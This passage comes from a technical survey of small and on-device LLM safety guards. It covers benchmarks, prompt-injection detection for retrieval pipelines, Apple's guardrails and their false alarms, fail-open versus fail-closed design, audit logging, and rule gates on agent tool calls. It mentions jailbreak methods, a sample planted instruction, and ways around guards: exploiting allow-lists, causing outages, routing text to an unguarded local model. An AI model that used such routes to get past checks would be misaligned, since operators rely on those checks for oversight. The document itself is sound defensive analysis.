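The finished model is 440 MB. On a Motorola phone, it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and at least 30 tokens a second after that. The verdict is in the first token, so the initial wait is nearly all of the delay. A pause of up to 2.5 seconds before every answer would be noticeable in a chat.

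Fedorov and colleagues compared the compressed model with the ordinary Llama Guard 3-1B on an internal test set.

| Language | F1, ordinary | F1, compressed | False-positive rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
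| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

In English, the compressed model did slightly better, probably because of its teacher. The paper claims an equal or higher F1 in five of the eight other languages, but its figures show this in only four. False alarms increased in six of the eight and decreased in none, and in French they rose sixfold. A developer who tested only in English would miss the increase. The 8-billion-parameter version was more accurate in English than both small models, with an F1 of 0.939 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%, but it takes up 14.9 GB.

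Quantisation does not reduce the number of parameters, although Wang and Li describe their 14-billion-parameter model as "quantized via GPTQ to 3.3B parameters". At four bits each, 14 billion weights take up about as much space as 3.5 billion 16-bit weights, which may explain the figure. The tables in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* list the same model at 15 billion parameters. A buyer comparing guards by parameter count could easily see the 3.3B figure and mistake this one for a small model.

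### A 15-million-parameter filter on three phones

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to check the user's prompt before an on-device model receives it. The encoder is a version of ELECTRA with 15 million parameters, less than a seventieth the size of the compressed Llama Guard. Nakka and colleagues were worried that quantising a model can remove its safety training. Three of the seven small models they tested on a phone answered more than 80% of plainly harmful requests.

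They trained the guard on a balanced set of prompts, built with OpenAI's GPT-4o, that a model should or should not answer. On held-out prompts from this set, it caught 98.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the rest. The six other small classifiers they tried had false-positive rates of 5.0% to 11.3%.

The phone tests used 170 harmful instructions from two public collections, AdvBench and Behaviors, both in plain form and with two jailbreak methods, DeepInception and AutoDAN. The guard filtered about 94% correctly, second to Google's ShieldGemma among the six guards compared. It cut the number of unsafe answers from the seven models by at least 87% on average. The average delay across a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21 was about 135 milliseconds.

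Every prompt in the phone tests was harmful, so the 94% "filtering accuracy" is recall. The perfect score against DeepInception, which wraps requests in layers of fiction, is particularly hard to interpret. Without harmless stories of the same form, the test cannot show whether the guard detected the harmful request or only the fictional framing. The only measured false-positive rate, 2.9%, comes from prompts that resemble the training data. Even at that rate, the shop from the earlier examples would get about 2,900 false alarms a day.

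### SAFESHIELD and the cost of a full check

A small guard can also be one part of a larger system. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) places four stages around the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first screens the request with pattern rules and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small injection detector, which Parapet also tested. The second classifies the user's intent, and the third retrieves supporting documents. The fourth checks the draft answer for harmful content, for consistency across repeated attempts and for agreement with the retrieved documents.

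The first stage immediately admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, whatever the other two checks would have found. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker who learned the patterns could use them to get past the input stage.

The team tested the input and output checks together on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a public collection by Anthropic.

| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
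|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| With SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 89.5% |

SAFESHIELD blocked 38 more harmful prompts than the bare model, but also 18 more harmless ones. That is a clear gain on a balanced test. In the shop, where one request in a thousand is an attack, the same rates would stop 19 more attacks and block about 9,000 more harmless customer requests each day.

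On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful prompts, the model alone gave unsafe answers to 15.75% of prompts, and the full system to 0.25%, or one prompt. Without the input stage, the rate was 6.75%. Removing only the output stage left the rate at 0.25%, so the input stage alone prevented nearly all the unsafe answers on these prompts.

The full system took an average of 297 milliseconds per HarmBench prompt, against 2,465 for the bare model, because the input stage rejected most prompts before the model began generating a response. With that stage removed, more prompts went through generation and the output checks, and the average rose to 4,008 milliseconds. Harmless requests don't get the speedup from early rejection, so latency measured on attacks alone is a poor estimate of how long ordinary users wait.

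Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with rejections at the input recorded but not enforced. The share of harmful requests intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, although every detector was still running. The full system correctly handled 83% of a mixed suite of 600 cases that the team assembled. It did worst at judging the safety of outputs, at 70%. In a smaller test, it blocked 104 of 107 hand-written variants of harmful prompts, including misspellings, jailbreaks and translations. This test, which the team describes as diagnostic, included no harmless variants.

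### Size, speed and accuracy in a single benchmark

Developers usually test their guards on different data and hardware. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 openly released guards on the same 44 datasets, sorted into 19 groups, and compared fifteen of them in detail, with sizes from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. For data with both harmful and harmless texts, the score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of harmless texts passed. For attack-only data, it is recall. The overall score is the geometric mean of the groups:

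overall score = (g₁ × g₂ × … × g₁₉)^(1/19).

The table lists eleven of the fifteen guards in the detailed comparison, with their F1 scores on the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English test set from NVIDIA.

| Guard | Parameters | Overall score | English prompt F1 | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 0.764 | 0.85 | 72 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 0.720 | 0.86 | 17 ms |
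| SingGuard | 2 billion | 0.755 | 0.84 | 53 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.743 | 0.82 | 14 ms |
| OpenGuardrails-Text | 15 billion | 0.738 | 0.82 | 63 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 0.726 | 0.86 | 153 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 0.724 | 0.86 | 97 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 0.712 | 0.85 | 37 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.663 | 0.76 | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 0.629 | 0.73 | 21 ms |
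| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.631 | 0.71 | 86 ms |

Comparisons of model size are fairest within a family. The largest Qwen3Guard takes about four times as long as the smallest and scores only 0.014 higher overall. The largest YuFeng-XGuard scores 0.044 higher than the smallest, with a similar increase in time. On English prompts, the smallest model in each of these two families scores within 0.01 of the largest. Across families, size predicts scores poorly, since the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scores below all three guards with 0.6 billion parameters.

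However, the gap between two guards can be much larger on one benchmark than on average. On StrongREJECT++, which has test sets in five languages, the large YuFeng guard scored 0.970 and the small one only 0.547. A developer choosing a small guard for a multilingual application should check the results for each language.

The benchmark paper ranks its own model third overall and discloses several limitations of the results. Three of the 19 groups are internal test sets used during development, and without them the model drops to fifth. Its recall on Russian prompt injections is 99.9%, but at least 27.1% of that test set also appears in its training data. Each guard ran only once, and no outside team has reproduced the results.

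Oblakov and colleagues also tested OpenGuardrails independently and measured an F1 of 82 out of 100 on the Aegis-2.0 prompts, while its developers, Wang and Li, report 90.1. The two papers agree to within about half a point on Llama Guard 3-8B, Llama Guard 4 and the Qwen3Guard models in their strict setting. The difference may come from how Oblakov and colleagues configured OpenGuardrails, since they say configuration could explain any unexpectedly low score. Until the difference is explained, 90.1 is best treated as the developers' own figure.

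Current guards still raise many false alarms. Across all the data, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26.8% of harmless texts and missed 15.6% of harmful ones, and the median guard had a false-positive rate of 22.7%. Several of the datasets consist of harmless texts that look dangerous, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false-positive rate was 1.6% on plainly written Russian requests, 15.9% on English ones, and 56.3% on 71 safe replies from a set held out until the model was final. Many of those replies continued a role-play that a jailbreak attempt had started, but contained nothing harmful. Informal rewording raised the share of harmful Russian requests that the guard missed from 4.1% to 30.7%.

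The latencies in the table were measured on a server handling one request at a time, so they can't be used to predict the delay on a phone. Software settings alone can double them. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14.3 milliseconds in the benchmark and 32.75 in a rerun with different settings on an A100, a data-centre processor. Memory use is easier to estimate. The model's weights take up 1.11 GiB at 16 bits each, and peak use with a 2,048-token input was 1.92 GiB. Computing the output scores only for the last token, where the verdict appears, reduced the peak to 1.39 GiB without changing any verdicts.

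### Planted instructions and the user's question

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's injection detector ranked near the bottom of the 35 guards, with overall scores below 0.001. Both are built to detect prompt injection, but most of the benchmark covers other kinds of harmful content. The overall score is also a geometric mean, so a near-zero result in any group lowers it sharply. The ranking can be very different on a test of injections.

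*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) builds a test for detecting prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation, where the attack sits in a retrieved document. Its guard model, nokast-secureRAG, has about 0.5 billion parameters and receives both the user's question and the document. A 35-billion-parameter model generated 5,233 labelled question-and-document pairs. A 120-billion-parameter model from another family relabelled them without seeing the first labels, and the two models agreed on 95.0% of the pairs. Rai trained the guard on 3,835 of the agreed pairs and tested it on another 659.

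| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regex rules | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| Prompt Guard (86 million parameters) | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Same 0.5-billion-parameter model, untrained | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% |

Llama Guard flagged harmless documents slightly more often than malicious ones, so it did no better than chance. Its training covers harm categories such as violence and weapons, not planted instructions. The first version of Prompt Guard caught most attacks but also flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless documents, which often contained ordinary instructions. Only nokast-secureRAG had the advantage of training on data from the same generator as the test.

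The user's question should help the guard judge retrieved text, because a sentence that is appropriate in one document can be suspicious in another. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a manual for a disk utility. The guard can treat it as part of the answer if the user asked how to clear a disk, but it would be suspicious in an article retrieved for a user who asked for today's news.

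Rai tested this with 120 pairs of documents that share such a sentence, harmless in one and malicious in the other. nokast-secureRAG labelled both documents correctly in 75.0% of pairs, ProtectAI's classifier in 54.2%, Llama Guard in 26.7%, the regex rules in 17.5% and Prompt Guard in 9.2%. These figures don't measure how much the question alone helps, because the text around the shared sentence also differs. ProtectAI's classifier got more than half of the pairs right from the documents alone.

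A second experiment better isolates the effect of the question. With the question hidden, recall on the main test fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%, while false positives on the 342 safe documents rose from 9 (2.6%) to 13 (3.8%). When Rai attached each document to the wrong question, there were 29 false positives. The guard therefore uses the question, mainly to clear harmless documents, but it can recognise most of the attacks in this test from the document alone.

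nokast-secureRAG writes a reason of about 36 words before its verdict, which makes it slow for its size. A single check took a median of 404 milliseconds, or 293 with faster serving software. In batches of 32 the average was 37 milliseconds per document, but that measures how many checks the system can complete, and one user would still wait much longer. Rai suggests dropping the written reason but has not tested a version without it.

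The guard flagged only 0.7% of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a collection of retrieved passages containing invented facts that lead a model to a wrong answer. The same model had flagged 14.3% before training. Rai suggests that training narrowed what the model detects to planted instructions, which these passages don't contain. Catching them would require checking whether each passage is true.

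## The case for local checks: privacy, independence and audit

A guard that fits on a phone can check a message without sending it anywhere. How much privacy this gives the user depends on where the message goes next.

### Where the text goes

Suppose a customer pastes a card number into a shop's chat. The shop could check the message on the customer's phone, on its own server or through a cloud provider's moderation service.

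| Place of the check | What leaves the phone for the check | Who could keep a copy | Who decides how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Nothing | The user, and the app in its local log | The user and the app's developer |
| Operator's server | The message | The shop and any company that hosts its server | Mainly the shop |
| Provider's cloud | The message | The shop, if it relays the message, and the provider | Each for its own copy |

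A provider that checks replies also receives the model's answers. Its terms determine what it may keep, and one service can have several sets of terms. Microsoft says it stores no prompts or completions for content filtering on its hosted OpenAI models, and does not use them to improve the filter without consent. That promise covers only filtering. The service also monitors for misuse, and Microsoft explains how it handles data for that purpose in a separate document. A shop that wants to tell customers how long a provider keeps their messages has to read the terms for the filter, the misuse monitoring and the model itself.

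Apple tries to enforce deletion through the design of its servers. The developer guide *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* (2026) quotes the five core requirements for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud service for AI requests. One is "stateless computation", which means that a server uses a request only to answer it and then deletes it. The server must still process the text in readable form. In June 2026, Apple extended the service to NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres, under the same five requirements. A user's text can therefore be processed in another company's data centre without any change in the app.

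A local check does little for privacy if the app then sends the message to a cloud model. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Content Safety* pairs a guard model on the developer's own machine with a main model at OpenAI. In the earlier example, the shop's guard flagged 1,094 of 100,000 daily messages. If that guard ran on customers' phones and blocked what it flagged, the other 98,906 messages would still go to the model's provider. Of the 1,094 messages kept on the phone, 999 would be false alarms.

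Privacy improves much more when the local check changes what the app sends. If the phone masks the card number before sending the message, the shop, the guard's provider and the model's provider all receive it without the number. Pattern rules can do this for card numbers, but not reliably for a sentence about an illness.

*Implement model-independent safety measures with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes the opposite arrangement, in which an interface applies Amazon's hosted guardrail to models running elsewhere, including on a customer's own servers. A company that runs its own model to keep text in-house would then be sending that text to Amazon to be checked.

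### Apple's built-in guardrails

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps on iPhones, iPads and Macs use a language model of about 3 billion parameters built into the operating system. The model and its guardrails run on the device, so an app can generate and check text without a server.

In Apple's 2025 talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, an engineer explains that the guardrails check both the model's input and its output. The input includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and tool calls. The output check is meant to block harmful text even when someone writes a prompt that gets past the input check. If either check blocks the text, the app receives a `guardrailViolation` error instead of an answer. Apple advises developers to ignore the error if the feature was running in the background without a request from the user. If the user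 is waiting, Apple says the app should explain that it cannot process the request, and perhaps offer an alternative.

Apple also tells developers not to rely on the built-in guardrails alone. Developers can add safety instructions, offer a menu of prepared prompts instead of a free text box, and write checks for their app's particular risks. For example, an app that generates bagel recipes needs an allergy warning, which a general filter for harmful content would not supply.

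Developers have complained mostly about false alarms. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer building a news reader found that the guardrails rejected many mainstream political articles. Another, working on a camping assistant, reported errors on more than half of all prompts, including questions about purifying water. A third, using a test version of the system, could not get the capital of France or any other real country they tried, but could ask about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next test version answered both kinds of question. In another thread, *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a sentence about a television comedy with a robot hero triggered the same error.

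An Apple employee apologised in the first thread and suggested a setting called `permissiveContentTransformations`, describing it as a way to turn the guardrails off for tasks such as summarising news. The model may still refuse, because the setting does not undo its safety training. The setting also applies only when the model returns plain text. In guided generation, where the model fills in a data structure that the app defines, the default guardrails stay on.

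The second limit caused trouble for the developer of a snooker app. According to *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", a professional player, failed under the default guardrails. It succeeded with the permissive setting and plain text output, but failed again when the app requested a structured player card. The developer wondered whether the model could return only the player's ID number. This would remove the name from the output but not from the question, so it would not help if the input check had blocked the request.

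Apple's cloud model has no permissive setting, according to a developer's post in the forum's *Foundation Models* section. The post describes an app that extracts names, depths and coordinates from pages about sunken warships. The input passed, but the guardrail filtered the output. Guided generation worked for some of the same pages, the opposite of what happened with the snooker app.

These reports don't give a false-positive rate, because people post when something breaks and few say how many requests went through. They do show which harmless subjects to put in a test set: deaths in the news, place names, surnames shared with politicians, and military history. The Apple employee added that the guardrails depend partly on the user's language and region, so developers should repeat the test for each market.

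### Updates and the end of Perspective API

A developer who relies on another company's check also depends on that company to keep it running and unchanged. Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, shows both risks. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* used it in their comment sections. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration.

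Customers who switch from Perspective to another tool cannot keep their thresholds. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed equivalent in a different classifier. Each customer has to choose a new threshold and test it on its own traffic.

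Jigsaw also retrained the model while the service was running, without version numbers or a change log. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version of the tool. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. An application that blocked everything labelled toxic would have blocked about half as many of these prompts, even though its own code had not changed. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a public benchmark. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change, but customers could not stay on the old version while they tested the new one.

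Perspective was free the whole time it ran, so a low price does not guarantee that a service will last. If the shop checks every message and reply, it makes 200,000 calls a day, and each hundredth of a cent that a provider charges per call adds $20 to the daily bill. A check on the customer's device has no such fee, but it uses the device's memory and battery.

Hosted services can also lock settings that a customer would like to change. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* states that customers cannot adjust the 0.8 threshold of its personal data filter.

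A developer who runs a check locally can still depend on the vendor that supplies the model. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, the documentation for the on-device model, lists three model versions so far, one each for system versions 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. Apple delivers them with ordinary system updates, so the developer's model changes when the user chooses to update. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests which used to work began to fail with guardrail errors around the release of iOS 26.5. That date matches none of the listed model changes, and the developer could not tell whether Apple had updated the guardrails separately from the model or something else had changed. In another thread, *Foundation Models*, the developer of a journaling app reports that it ran without trouble on iOS 26 but met constant refusals on the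 test version of iOS 27.

A developer has real control over a guard only if its files ship with the app or sit on the developer's own server. Tools can also let developers decide when to adopt a change. When Langflow, a program for assembling LLM applications, introduced a new guardrail component, saved projects kept the old one until their owners chose to switch.

The drawback of a frozen guard is that it misses new attacks. A hosted provider can fix a newly discovered weakness for all its customers at once, but a fix to a guard inside an app reaches users only after the developer releases an update and they install it. If 80% of users have installed the update after a month, the other 20% still run the weak version, and an attacker can deliberately avoid updating.

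A hosted service also receives attacks aimed at many customers, so an attempt against one can lead to better protection for the rest. Privacy promises limit this benefit, because a provider that stores no prompts for filtering and does not train on them without consent, as Microsoft describes, has less to learn from. It can still use its own tests and data from customers who agree. A customer should ask how a provider learns about new attacks before counting this as an advantage.

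Whoever holds the device also controls a local guard. They can copy it, study it and try thousands of prompts without anyone counting the attempts, or avoid it by running a different model. One developer in the Apple thread considered catching the guardrail error and passing the text to a downloaded model, because the guardrail had rejected a journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. Someone with harmful intentions could do the same. A guard on the device therefore suits people who want its help, such as a customer who would rather not send a card number. To stop a customer from claiming false refunds, the shop needs a check on a server that the customer cannot alter.

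### What happens when the check stops working

An application needs a rule for what to do when its guard returns no result. It can fail open and let the request through unchecked, or fail closed and refuse it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version) describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the application still receives the model's answer, with the ordinary status code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error message, where the filter's results would normally be, stating that "the contents are not filtered". An application that looks only at the status code will treat the answer as checked. To fail closed, the application must look for that message and discard the answer.

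The better choice depends on what an attack costs. If the shop's guard is down for 15 minutes and traffic is even through the day, about 1,042 requests arrive in that time, and about one of them is an attack. Failing open lets that attack through to the model. Failing closed turns away about 1,041 ordinary customers to stop it. Let L be the loss from an unchecked attack, c the cost of turning away a harmless request and p the share of requests that are attacks. Failing closed is cheaper when

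p × L > (1 − p) × c, or L / c > (1 − p) / p.

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, refusing unchecked requests is worthwhile only if an attack does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing a customer. A fraudulent refund could do that much harm, but a rude poem almost certainly would not. The shop can therefore decide separately for each function, for example by suspending refunds while still answering questions about opening hours.

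The attack share can also rise during an outage. Someone who notices that the guard is down, or who can overload it, will send attacks then. If attacks rise to one request in ten, the ratio falls from 999 to 9. Attackers therefore have a reason to cause outages in systems that fail open.

Systems that fail closed can refuse people for reasons unrelated to safety. *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC* reports a developer's test of image analysis on Private Cloud Compute, in which every request after about 20 images failed until the app restarted. The logs suggested that the limit came from the component that looks for sensitive content, not from the model. Requests may also fail without warning. *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?* reports a developer's measurements of one request that succeeded in 1.4 seconds and a following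 one that failed after 494 milliseconds, with no earlier signal that an app could have used to switch to the on-device model.

A local check can run without a network only if its model files are already on the device. *How to fix guardRailViolationError with Foundation Models on XCode 26* (2025) describes a Mac on which the files had not downloaded because the system was set to American English and Siri to Australian English. The framework still reported the model as available, then returned a guardrail violation for harmless prompts. Once the developer matched the two languages, the download began and the error went away. Azish, in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* (2026), warns that this one error covers both real safety rejections and set-up failures. An app that logs every such error as unsafe content will wrongly record some users as having submitted it.

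### What a record needs

To replay a verdict, a reviewer runs the same check on the same input and compares the results. This requires little more than the input text and the rule's version for a pattern rule, but a longer record for a guard model.

| What to record | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, or a hash of it | To confirm that the replay uses the same text |
| Policy version | To apply the policy in force at the time |
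| Identity of the model's weights | To detect a changed model under the same name |
| Score and threshold | To tell a clear case from a borderline one |
| Software version and numerical settings | To reproduce how the guard cut, padded and rounded the input |
| Rule or category | To trace a false alarm to its cause |
| Action and time | To establish whether the app blocked the text or only logged it |

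A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text or file. The same input always gives the same hash, and in practice no two inputs share one. If a customer disputes a verdict and supplies the message, the shop can compute the message's hash and compare it with the record to confirm that this was the message checked. The shop cannot recover a message from its hash, so if it records only hashes, it can replay a check only when someone supplies the message.

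A hash does not always conceal the text. Suppose a message consists only of a 16-digit card number, and an intruder knows the bank's six-digit prefix. The checksum determines the last digit, which leaves nine unknown digits and a billion possible numbers. A computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret stored separately from the hashes, prevents this as long as the intruder does not obtain the secret.

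A customer of a hosted guard cannot fill in the whole table, because the provider holds the weights and controls the batches. Even at temperature zero, batching can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, each sum rounds to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions, and the rounding differences can reverse the verdict if "safe" and "unsafe" have almost equal scores. A fixed random seed would not help, because a seed controls random draws and at temperature zero there should be none.

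The provider can also move requests to different processors or update the model without changing the model's name. An operator using its own server can keep the weights, software and batch size constant and record them.

A system can keep complete audit records and still make wrong decisions. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) packages each policy as a numbered version that specifies which evidence a decision needs, when a person must review it and what the log must contain. Old records keep their version number, so an organisation can rerun past cases under a new policy and see which decisions would change. On 600 test tasks, the variant with full auditing recorded every required field, but only 53.8% of its decisions were correct.

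Adding fixed rules that could overrule the model raised accuracy to 61.2%. Of the 401 decisions the rules changed, 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another. The gain came from one type of task, detecting conflicts between policies, where the right answer was always to send the case for review. On the other 450 tasks, the rules lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. The team had studied these tasks while developing the rules, and a single expert had written the reference answers, so performance on new cases could be worse.

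### SOCpilot: checking plans against fixed rules

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) built a check with an audit trail for security teams that respond to computer break-ins. A language model reads the facts of an incident and drafts a plan from a list of five permitted actions, such as disconnecting a machine or restoring it. A rule engine then compares the plan with the policy and repairs the plan before it reaches a human analyst, who decides what to do.

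Each of the engine's rules makes an action compulsory, requires another action before it, or requires approval for it. Suppose the model proposes only to restore a machine. One rule requires the team to collect evidence first, so the engine inserts that step and logs an ordering violation. Another rule requires approval for restoring, and the file contains none, so the engine removes the restoration and logs a second violation. The analyst receives a plan to collect evidence and two records identifying the rules that were violated.

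Barbieri and colleagues tested this on 200 real incidents from a financial organisation. Two hosted models each drafted two plans per incident, one with the policy in the prompt and one without, for 800 plans in total.

| Model | Policy in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Actions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36.0% | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87.0% | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54.0% | 113 |
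| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47.0% | 98 |

Giving Claude the policy more than doubled its violations, while GPT-5.2 improved slightly. The study does not establish why, but it shows that a developer cannot assume a model will follow a policy just because the prompt contains it. The rule engine removed all 466 actions that violated the policy, 431 of which were proposals to restore a machine.

The paper also reports that these removals never reduced the overlap with what human analysts had done, but they could not have, because the analysts had taken none of the 466 removed actions in the same incident. The analysts' record of no violations in 200 cases also depends partly on the method. The public files contain no real approval logs, so the team's conversion rules supplied the approvals for the analysts' actions. A supervisor might have accepted some of the restorations that the engine removed. The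 800 plans triggered only the two approval rules, so they did not test the rules on compulsory steps and ordering.

The audit trail is the stronger part of the work. Before the test, the team fixed the incidents, actions, rules, prompts and model names in a manifest. It also stored a hash of each prompt and of the rules that translated the analysts' notes into actions. If any of these change later, the result counts as a separate evaluation. An outsider can rerun the rule engine on the published material and check the totals without calling either model.

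The plans can't be reproduced as reliably. Both models ran at temperature zero, yet the number of restorations removed ranged from 422 to 435 across three repetitions of the test. The engine's own repairs are deterministic. Barbieri and colleagues decided against using a second language model as the judge partly because language model output can vary between runs.

### Logs as a risk and a legal duty

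A detailed log can undo the privacy that a local check provides. Flagged messages are more likely than others to contain card numbers, threats or accounts of self-harm, and a log collects this material in one place. Barbieri and colleagues name logs, prompts and saved snapshots among the main ways their data could leak. The organisation's original incident files never left its premises. Software replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers, machine names and user names before publication, and both the organisation and the researchers checked the result. Most organisations will not do all this, but they can keep the versions, scores and keyed hashes for a long time and delete the text much sooner. They then cannot replay old verdicts unless someone else has the message.

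The law sets minimum logging requirements for some systems. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help identify risks and let the system's provider and the organisation using it monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

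These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A shop's refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

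For most high-risk systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain or require that anyone be able to replay a verdict. Its duty to keep logs covers those under a company's control, which may exclude logs that a guard on the user's phone stores only there. A recruitment firm that moved its checks onto applicants' phones would give them more privacy, but it might have no record of a verdict that an applicant disputed.

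## Fixed rules on an agent's tool calls

A tool-call gate can test an exact condition before a call runs, because tool calls have a fixed form. A customer can ask for a refund in countless ways, but to request it from the payment software, the model must name a tool and fill in arguments of set types, such as an order number and an amount of money. The software can also look up the current state, including who placed the order and how much the shop has already refunded.

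A list of permitted tools is not enough to enforce a policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for training guards on tool calls, notes that an agent can break a policy with a permitted tool, because compliance depends on the arguments, the records involved and the state at the time of the call. Every violation in its test set involves a permitted tool.

### From a refund policy to a verdict

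Suppose the shop's policy reads: "The assistant may refund an order only to the customer who placed it, and never for more than the customer paid. A manager must approve refunds above $100 per order." The payment tool takes an order number and an amount, and sends the money to the original card. A developer could write the rule like this:

```
order = find_order(call.order_id)
total = order.refunded + call.amount

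if order is missing:                        refuse
if order.customer != session.customer:      refuse
if call.amount <= 0:                        refuse
if total > order.paid:                      refuse
if total > 100:                             send to a manager
otherwise:                                  allow
```

The customer's identity comes from the login session, so the model cannot change it. The rule counts earlier refunds because an agent could otherwise get around the $100 limit with three refunds of $50. The shop must also run the check and the refund as one database operation. If it doesn't, two simultaneous requests could both find no earlier refund, and both would pass.

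With customer 12 signed in, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Requested call | The shop's records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 on order 1047 | Customer 12 paid $60 | Allow |
| The same call again | $60 already refunded | Refuse |
| Refund $60 on order 2093 | Order belongs to customer 55 | Refuse |
| Refund $140 on order 1188 | Customer 12 paid $140 | Send to a manager |

The customer might write "My parcel never came", make the same complaint in Spanish, or claim that a manager has already agreed. The rule gives the same verdict each time if the model makes the same call and the records are the same, because the message is not an input to the rule. Rewording the message can still change which call the model makes. A persuasive customer might get $60 back for a parcel that did arrive, since the rule checks the owner and the amount but not whether the complaint is true.

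### A language for rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers the rule, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the LLM reconsider, although reconsidering makes the outcome depend on a model again.

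A rule applies only when all its checks are true. If the shop's developer put "wrong customer" and "over the limit" in a single rule, it would stop only refunds that met both conditions. To stop refunds that meet either one, the developer needs a separate rule for each.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for an agent that writes and runs code, based on descriptions of the 25 kinds of risk in the test. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, apparently because it leaves out two categories in which the agent's code lacked the intended flaw. The team inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run. For an agent controlling a robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in the test, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

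The team also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the robot, the paper reports that these rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But its results table gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall, so it is unclear how many risky cases the rules missed.

### Compiling a written policy

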